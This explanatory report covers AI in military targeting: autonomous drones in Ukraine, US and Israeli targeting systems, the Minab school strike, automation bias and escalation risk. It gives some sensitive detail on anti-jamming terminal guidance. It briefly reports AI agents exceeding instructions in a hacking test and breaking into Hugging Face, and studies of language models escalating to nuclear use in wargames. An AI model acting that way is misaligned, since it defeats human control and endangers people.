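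Approving an attack is the step that armed forces most often promise to leave to people. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian soldiers still made the decision to attack and could override the software. But AI is increasingly used to prepare that decision. In the United States, a project called Agent Network uses AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Even as a decision-support system, it could have a large influence, because a commander chooses among the options it presents and may never learn what the agents left out.

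In the strike itself, the software may take over completely. Manufacturers told CSIS that one of the most widely used targeting systems on Ukrainian drones is VGI-9, which works like this:

1. The pilot enters a code, so that the enemy can't use the targeting system if they capture the drone.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area by video. If jamming interferes, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
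3. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks on.
4. The software flies the final approach. If the radio link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards thinner armour.

The last step is to assess the damage. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes AI that analyses satellite and drone images for this purpose. A person then has to decide whether to attack again, which would restart the cycle.

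### How much terminal guidance changes

A human pilot has trouble steering a drone through the last few hundred metres to its target. The video can arrive two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck doing 80 km/h moves 45 to 65 metres. Hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends. The Russian army also protects valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the link within 200 to 300 metres. If software locks on to the target from a kilometre away, the drone no longer needs the link by the time it comes within the jammer's range.

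CSIS reports that this raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. If each drone has probability $p$ of a hit, an army needs $1/p$ drones per hit on average. That is about 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%, which fits CSIS's finding that one or two drones now often do the work of eight or nine. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a suitable module, with a camera and a small computer, for $50–100. Suppose, for illustration, that the drone itself costs $500. A hit then costs about $3,300 without the module and $800 with it:

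$$\frac{500}{0.15} \approx 3{,}300, \qquad \frac{500+100}{0.75} = 800.$$

These hit rates come from interviews, some of them with people who make the systems, and nobody has published a controlled trial. A "hit" also means only that the drone struck within a reasonable distance of the aiming point, which may disable a tank without destroying it. The improvement is smallest for highly skilled pilots, who CSIS found succeed 30–50% of the time by hand. The software would roughly double their success rate. It helps an army most by letting ordinary soldiers hit targets more often than its best pilots do by hand, after half an hour to a day of training.

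This guidance was still rare in Ukraine when CSIS wrote about it. In 2024 the Ukrainian army began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million the country built that year.

Russia has gone further in making terminal guidance standard. Every mass-produced version of its Molniya drone, which volunteers designed in garages from foam and plywood before the state paid for mass production, has a basic form of it. The software follows whatever moving, high-contrast object the operator has locked onto, even if the signal drops, but it can't identify what the object is. According to Bondar, the Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas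 would have cost $11 million in total, compared with $20 million for the Lancets.

Claims about the Lancet by its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, should be treated with some caution. The company says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would suggest very capable guidance. But Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one such strike told CSIS that the Lancet moved as if a person were steering it.

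### Drones that pick their own targets

In all these examples a person has chosen the target. In July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. According to investigators cited in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, people sent the drone to the general area, but the software picked the exact target, most likely some propane tanks.

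This appears to contradict CSIS's statement in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". The Decoder made the contradiction look worse by repeating that finding in April 2026 as though it were still current, but the dates of the evidence explain most of it.

CSIS's 2025 study mainly covered Ukrainian systems and drew on interviews with Ukrainians and their suppliers. The clearest evidence of autonomy since then comes from a Russian drone, the V2U, which carries a warhead of about three kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. It navigates without satellite signals and searches for targets with its camera, reportedly using YOLOv5, a freely available program for recognising objects in images. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov's estimate that Russia was using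 as many as 30 to 50 a day in May 2025, partly to train the software.

The V2U drones that Ukraine captured in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have contacted them. Those it captured in October and November had no modem or any other means of communication, so nobody could have approved their targets in flight. On this basis, Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system.

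In May 2025, before that change, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as a sign that the drones made a decision as a group, but V2Us still had modems at the time, so an operator might have played some part. She also suggests that the drones recognise each other by painted marks on their wings, though she acknowledges that she inferred this from their behaviour.

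The evidence for the strike in Zaporizhzhia is better, because investigators had the wreckage. The drone had no communication antennas. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the drone's object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight, and the software suggests it was looking for something rather than flying to a fixed point. However, the investigators are on one side of the war and can only infer what the drone was aiming at.

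Autonomy has also reached Russia's cheapest weapons. Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that hit its target using only an onboard camera and computer, with no antennas for an operator's signal. Rambler's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* reports that he thinks Russia may have used the V2U to train the software, and that he expects most drones will soon fly to an area, look for targets and attack by themselves. If he is right about the V2U, Russia tried out autonomy on a small number of drones and then added it to one it launches by the thousand. Much of the public evidence on both drones comes from him and from Ukrainian military intelligence, so the reports are not all independent.

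Ukraine has similar weapons. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets on their own after soldiers launch them towards an area. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets at a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto the Russian military targets they find. The Hornet is an autonomous weapon if no operator confirms the target before it strikes, which Brown implies but does not state.

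According to *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), the Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones may have killed people in a battlefield test around mid-2024. That would be well before CSIS's study. The account rests on one developer's word, and a single test is compatible with CSIS's finding that Ukrainian forces did not routinely use such weapons.

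The rest of the disagreement comes from definitions. CSIS used "autonomy" to mean a system's ability to achieve its goals in a complex and unpredictable environment with little or no supervision. A drone that can only look for propane tanks doesn't meet that standard. But a weapon counts as autonomous if it selects and attacks a target after somebody activates it, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia did that if the investigators are right. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly distinguishes software for a specific task, such as locking onto a target, from AI that makes higher-level decisions. So autonomous weapons have very probably killed people in Ukraine, even though no known weapon there can plan and fight by itself.

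People can still control unmanned weapons. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that such robots had completed over 22,000 missions in three months. These numbers measure how many soldiers stayed out of danger, not how much the machines decided. In a similar attack in December 2024, people controlled all the robots remotely.

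Russia built these weapons without advanced AI research of its own. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. The V2U and the drone in Zaporizhzhia both used small computers from the American company Nvidia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the computer isn't on sale in Russia but is available through resellers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russian developers also adapt free models, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen, for command and targeting software.

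### American programmes

The United States has the largest plans and publishes more about them than other countries, but much of what it has announced is not yet in service. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". It set up seven "pace-setting projects", the second of which is Agent Network. Another, Swarm Forge, is a programme that pairs combat units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*.

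Agent Network is further along, since the department has launched it with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. It builds on work by Palantir, the software company whose products also underpin the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and on agent software from a smaller firm, Lumbra. But most claims in the official announcement describe what the system will do. The department says Agent Network speeds up targeting, but this is a goal for now because the tests and operational evaluations it has promised are still to come.

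In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some of these firms' large language models have since run on its classified networks, although Anthropic later came into conflict with the department over how the models were used. The way general-purpose models behave is therefore relevant to targeting. An agent that goes beyond its instructions in a hacking test may do something similar when it searches intelligence files. If a commander makes the final decision, the likely result would be a bad recommendation rather than an unauthorised attack.

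The Pentagon also set out a plan in December 2025 to order 30,000 small attack drones, at about $5,000 each, for delivery by July 2026. The aim was to get cheap weapons in large numbers, so the plan is weak evidence of how much AI the drones carry.

Spending is due to rise much faster. Inside Government Contracts reports that the 2027 budget request includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the $226 million or so it had previously received. Including all other budget lines for drones and defences against them, the total is nearly $74 billion. This is only a request, and a group that grows this quickly may struggle to spend the money well.

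On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic and autonomous systems for all the armed services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, will lead it. In April Hegseth had spoken of a "sub-unified" command, meaning one beneath a larger command, and DIU's *Autonomous Warfare*, a page by the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, uses the same term. A separate regional command with the same name already existed, which U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) had announced in April. The national command is best treated as still being set up, and creating it did not put any new weapon into service.

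A better guide to what the armed forces actually have is a review that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published on 14 October 2026. It examined ten projects out of more than 300 that use AI. Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency of that name, describes several of them:

| Project | What the AI is for | Stage |
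|---|---|---|
| Army's XM30 fighting vehicle | Finding and tracking enemy drones | Planned |
| Special Operations Command's CHAOS | Letting air and sea drones from different makers work together | In development |
| Cyber Command's agents | Gathering data for cyber operations in one place | In development |
| Marine Corps' agents | Advising small units that have lost contact with headquarters | In testing |
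| Navy's uncrewed vessels | Recognising targets | Entering service |
| Space Force's surveillance | Spotting threats, including weapons disguised as debris | Entering service |
| Intelligence agencies' image search | Finding military objects in satellite pictures and video | In use |

Only one of these is clearly in regular use, and it works at the first step of the cycle, where a mistake would waste an analyst's time before it could lead to anyone's death. The auditors chose the ten as examples, so the proportions may not hold for the other 290 or more.

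GAO also asked an official from each project about its risks. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations. A team that looks for risks should find some. It is more worrying that three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, and that four said their system's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

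Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon division responsible for AI oversight had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also runs Agent Network and has promised commanders faster targeting.

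### Israel and China

Israel's best-known AI systems propose targets for ordinary aircraft to attack. In November 2023 the Israeli army said that one of these systems, the Gospel, uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly and gives recommendations to a human analyst. Journalists at the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that it mainly proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new AI tools produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

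A second system, Lavender, rated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group, according to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whose accounts +972 published in April 2024. They said that early in the war that began in October 2023, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack.

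The two sides agree that software gathered the information and that people authorised the strikes. They disagree about how much judgement those people applied, which matters more than whether the program counts as AI. Lavender worked as a filing system if officers checked each name against separate intelligence, but if they mostly accepted its ratings, the software effectively selected whom to kill, although nobody would classify it as an autonomous weapon. Even on the officers' account, Lavender could not launch a weapon, but it may have put far more people in danger than the V2U has.

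China is the hardest case to judge because it has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, so outsiders have no wreckage to examine and no opposing army to interview. Its role as a supplier of parts and drones is the best documented. The V2U's motors and batteries are Chinese, as is the circuit board that holds its Nvidia computer. Ukrainian soldiers fly large numbers of Mavic drones made by the Chinese company DJI, even though China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine.

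There are many claims about the Chinese army's own AI weapons but little proof. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed patents, research papers and procurement records, and found that the army and its suppliers were trying to use models by the Chinese company DeepSeek for planning, target recognition and robotic vehicles. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. Reuters could not establish that all of these products existed. Patents and tenders are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has. Kronshtadt's swarm also looked convincing at exhibitions, and people learned only during a war that it was missing. Chinese systems have had no comparable test, so their absence from the record of autonomous attacks does not mean that China is behind.

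## How automated targeting selects the wrong people

A targeting system can select the wrong people without malfunctioning or having aims of its own. The people who run it may give it outdated information, use it in conditions it has not been tested in, or trust its output too much. Wreckage and procurement records can show which weapons contain AI, but not how often those weapons kill people who were not legitimate targets.

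### Outdated information

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. By October the Pentagon had not published its investigation, but officials who took part in it had anonymously described the findings to Bloomberg.

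The school stood on land that once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by about 2017, and a football field a year later. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database. The database still listed the school as a military site when the war began.

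The planners used Maven, the Pentagon's decision-support system. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had relied on it too heavily and expected it to detect old or inconsistent intelligence, which it failed to do. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The officials named other causes too: the White House had ordered an overwhelming attack, which left little time for checks, and the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to protect civilians. No member of those teams had reviewed the site.

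The investigators therefore blame people for relying too much on AI. They are not reported to have said that an AI chose the school, and there is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. According to Futurism, officials had told the New York Times in March that the bombing was ultimately "human error", whatever the inquiry found about AI. A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

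Better image recognition would not have saved the school if the software never examined a recent image. Maven's speed probably made the old mistake more dangerous, because it removed hours in which somebody might have looked at a recent image.

Even up-to-date data can mislead. No sensor can detect membership of an armed group, so software must infer it from other things, such as whom a man calls. A doctor or landlord may call the same people as a fighter does. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and "inexact approximations" of this general kind.

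### Unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

Image-recognition software learns from labelled examples and works best on pictures that resemble them. Smoke, snow or an unusual camera angle can make a familiar object look new. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

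Those figures are two years old, and Maven has probably improved. They also combine two kinds of error, so they don't show which is more common. If the software overlooks a missile launcher, the army loses a target, but if it labels a bus as a missile launcher, the passengers may die.

An enemy will try to create conditions in which the software fails. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Camouflage mostly makes the software miss targets, which doesn't directly harm civilians. But a commander whose drones keep missing hidden tanks may lower the confidence level at which the software reports a target, and it will then also mistake more tractors for tanks.

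Disguise puts civilians in danger. If fighters learn that targeting software tracks their phones, they can give the phones to other people, and the software will track those people instead. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, says Hamas systematically places its fighters and equipment among civilians. To the extent that this is true, both people and software have less evidence to distinguish fighters from civilians.

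### Few combatants among many civilians

Software that is rarely wrong about any one person can still produce a list with many mistakes. Suppose an army screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 2% are combatants, using software that detects 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians.

There are 20,000 combatants, and the software flags 18,000 of them. There are 980,000 civilians, and it flags 9,800. The list has 27,800 names, and 35% of them belong to civilians. In general, if $c$ is the proportion of combatants, $h$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of civilians on the list is

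$$\frac{f(1-c)}{hc+f(1-c)} = \frac{0.01\times0.98}{0.90\times0.02+0.01\times0.98} \approx 0.35.$$

The result depends heavily on how common combatants are among the people screened, as the next table shows for the same software.

| Combatants in the population | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
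| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |

A system that does well at the front, where most people are soldiers, may do very badly in a city, where most are civilians, even if it recognises combatants equally well in both places. A test on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians would not reveal this.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if the software found every combatant, civilians would still make up 33% of the list. The army could get their share down to 5% by cutting the false-alarm rate from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand. It could also screen fewer people, for example only those whom other evidence already connects to an armed group, or check each name by an independent method. If this check removed nine out of ten civilians and no combatants, 980 civilians would remain, about 5%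 of the list.

The best-known real target list is attributed to Israel's Lavender system and reportedly had as many as 37,000 names. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, which summarises press coverage of that account, puts the reported error rate at 10%.

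If this means that 10% of the people on the list did not belong there, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Gaza has very roughly half a million adult men, so the software would have been wrong about fewer than one civilian man in a hundred. The true number of mistakes could be higher or lower, because it depends on whom the army counts as a militant. A broad definition makes the list look more accurate, even though the people on it are no more dangerous.

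### Hurried approval

A person usually makes the second check, and its value depends on what that person does. One Israeli officer told +972 that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. That check would not remove any civilian men from the list. According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had picked someone, and often served only as a "rubber stamp". At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

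The IDF disputes this and maintains that Lavender is only a database. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and somebody must weigh the military advantage of each target against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF's description of its rules and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because people may not have followed the rules in practice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also doubt part of the +972 account. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they think the early reports of decisions taken in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders who set the threshold bear more of the responsibility and hurried reviewers bear less, but the list would be no more accurate.

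Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, could make reviewers ineffective even when they have more time. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, deferred to a machine. They had to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

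People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice, and more often when the task was harder. With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore be worse than none, which is a concern for an army that gives its staff a short course on a new system. But switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct.

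Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. This time they counted errors in the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected the AI's correct answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |
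| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but the cadets were also much better at the task to begin with. They got 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this difference, but perhaps not all of it.

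The experiment probably makes people look more independent than they would be in a targeting cell. Each participant had to decide alone before seeing the AI's answer, but an officer who reviews a list sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate opinion. The task also had no real consequences, which could affect the results in either direction.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but if an army overstates how well it has tested a system, even well-trained officers will pass on more of its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers probably check a recommendation less closely after seeing many good ones.

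In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People also contributed, because the units routinely left the automated settings on. The rare-target problem was also extreme in this case. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so almost everything in the sky was friendly, and even a tiny false-alarm rate would mean that most alarms were false.

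### The same mistake many times

Automation can increase the number of wrong targets even if it makes each target more likely to be right. Kochavi's figures for Gaza are 50 targets a year before the new tools and 100 a day with them. If, for illustration, people had been wrong about 10% of their targets and the tools were wrong about 1%, the army would go from five wrong targets a year to one a day.

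The number of people who might notice a mistake doesn't grow with the number of targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had relied on more than two thousand support staff. Many of those two thousand would have handled the evidence and could have questioned it.

A program's errors are also less independent than people's. If one analyst wrongly believes that men who often change phones are militants, colleagues who don't share this belief may correct some of the resulting errors. A program that uses the same rule will apply it to every man in the territory on the same day. Reviewers who check its list against the database it drew on won't find the mistake, because both contain it.

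Engineers can correct a program everywhere at once, which nobody can do with two thousand analysts. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven new tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target. A person familiar with the tools said they have already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the correction came after the school was destroyed, and the public can't see how many anomalies the tools still miss.

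### Whether people would do better

People also select the wrong targets. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. In the researchers' experiment, people also rejected good advice from the AI far more often than they accepted bad advice. A policy aimed only at automation bias could make such errors more common.

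Software has some advantages in sparing civilians. It doesn't get tired, frightened or vengeful. A drone can wait for a clearer view because it has no crew to protect. Terminal guidance can help a small warhead hit a truck where a less accurate weapon might hit the house beside it. Even the Minab strike provides an argument for automation, since people left the 2019 warning in the wrong system, and a program that compared the two systems could have found it.

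The usual reply to the claim that AI can make targeting more accurate is that armies have mostly used automation for other purposes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could refine targeting, but finds that the evidence from Gaza points more to speed than to accuracy. Accurate weapons also can't make up for a badly chosen target. The precision missiles at Minab struck a building that the database listed as military. According to +972's sources, the Israeli army preferred unguided bombs for alleged junior militants, which would have cancelled much of the benefit of finding the right person. The IDF says that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, and that aircraft computers make the others accurate too.

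A fair comparison would give software and people the same information and the same amount of time. Analysts were more accurate than Maven, at 84% against 60%, but they would probably not maintain 84% if they had to prepare a thousand targets in a day. If an army is going to attack a thousand targets regardless, careful use of software may well save civilians. But if it could not have found that many without the software, the alternative is fewer strikes, and the software would have to be very accurate to leave civilians safer. The second case seems closer to what happened in Gaza and Iran, where reports suggest that automation greatly increased the number of targets.

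### The records that would settle it

To find out whether automation makes targeting more or less accurate, investigators would need a record of what the system recommended in each case and at what confidence level, what the reviewer checked and for how long, and whom the strike hit. They would need the same records for targets that people chose without the system. They would also need cases in which a reviewer rejected a recommendation, to tell whether human approval removes mistakes or just delays them, and the number of people the system screened, to calculate its false-alarm rate.

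By a standard statistical calculation, a sample of about 430 strikes of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 5%. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Establishing who the dead were is harder than collecting a large enough sample, particularly if the army that killed them does the counting and has an interest in calling them combatants.

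Armies have several reasons not to publish such records. Details of what a system looks for would help an enemy evade it. That concern is legitimate, but an army could publish total error rates without revealing much. Records of mistakes can also become evidence in a war-crimes case or embarrass a government. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that senior officials wanted to withhold the Minab report until after the congressional elections. According to KEYT, members of Congress said the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

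Some records may not exist, since some officials in GAO's review didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems. Israel has not given outsiders access to its systems, and RUSI concludes that without full access nobody can establish how far the claims about Lavender are true.

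## How AI could escalate a crisis, and the nuclear case

A single targeting mistake like the one at Minab can kill hundreds of people, but not the ten million in Sotala's definition of a catastrophic risk. AI could contribute to a disaster of that size if it helped to turn a crisis between nuclear-armed states into a nuclear war. The AI would need very little ability of its own, because the weapons already exist and it would only have to mislead, hurry or frighten the people in charge of them.

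AI could escalate a crisis in three ways even if no government wanted a war. Automatic systems on opposing sides could react to each other faster than people can intervene. AI advisers could recommend escalation. Or a state could come to fear that its opponent's AI can find or disable its nuclear weapons, and decide to use them before it loses them.

### Machines that react to each other

In the stock market crash of May 2010, automated programs sold as prices fell, which pushed prices down further and triggered more selling. Opposing armies could create a similar loop by accident. Suppose an air-defence system locks its radar onto a drone. The drone's software treats a radar lock as the start of an attack and jams the radar, and the air-defence system automatically fires on anything that jams it. The two sides are now fighting, though nobody ordered it and both had programmed their machines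 to defend themselves.

Speed alone does not make such a loop dangerous. Suppose each response is $k$ times as forceful as the action it answers, an exchange takes $\tau$ seconds, and an officer needs $T$ seconds to understand what is happening and stop it. By then the force in use has changed by a factor of

$$k^{T/\tau}.$$

If two machines traded attacks once a second and each response was 10% stronger than the last, the attacks would grow about 300-fold in the minute an officer needs to understand the fight, unless one side ran out of weapons first. If each response was 10% weaker, the fight would die out before the officer understood it. The danger therefore comes from combining speed with rules that make a machine hit back harder than it was hit.

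An escalating war differs from a stock market crash in several ways, most of which make the war harder to stop or undo. In 2010 a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No institution can pause two armies in this way, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Casualties also lead to demands for revenge, whereas low prices attract buyers who stop the fall. War is safer in one respect, because ships, aircraft and troops take hours or days to move, which gives people time to think.

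The comparison fits cyberattacks best, since they need no physical movement. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University fears automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the other side's AI had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or carried out an order. Even OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a foreign government would know much less about where an attack came from.

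On the other hand, a government doesn't usually have to answer a cyberattack within minutes. If hackers shut down a port, the government can spend a month finding out who they were before it retaliates. The exception is an attack on the networks that warn of nuclear missiles or carry launch orders, because a government losing those networks may think a nuclear attack is about to follow. Sisson therefore wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes similar red lines and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

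Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, suggests in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that states build automatic "firebreaks" into their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. A firebreak would work roughly like the five-second pause in 2010, but each side would have to install its own and could not easily check whether the other had done so.

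### Advisers that favour escalation

An AI that controls no weapons could still make war more likely if leaders followed its advice. Researchers have tested this by having language models play leaders in invented crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They used five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to run eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Some games began peacefully, and others after an invasion or a cyberattack. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant,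 which governments would be unlikely to use for advice.

That test had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have behaved better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. In the study, 214 national security experts played a crisis between the United States and China in teams, without nuclear options, and the researchers gave the same crisis to language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. The models' choices did not differ significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists rather than as aggressive sociopaths, which suggests that the models were a poor substitute for people.

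Both studies used models that are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

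In every turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of being replaced with a more violent one. The opponent could not tell that this was a mistake.

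For each model, the next table shows the share of its games in which it reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the opponent's homeland.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
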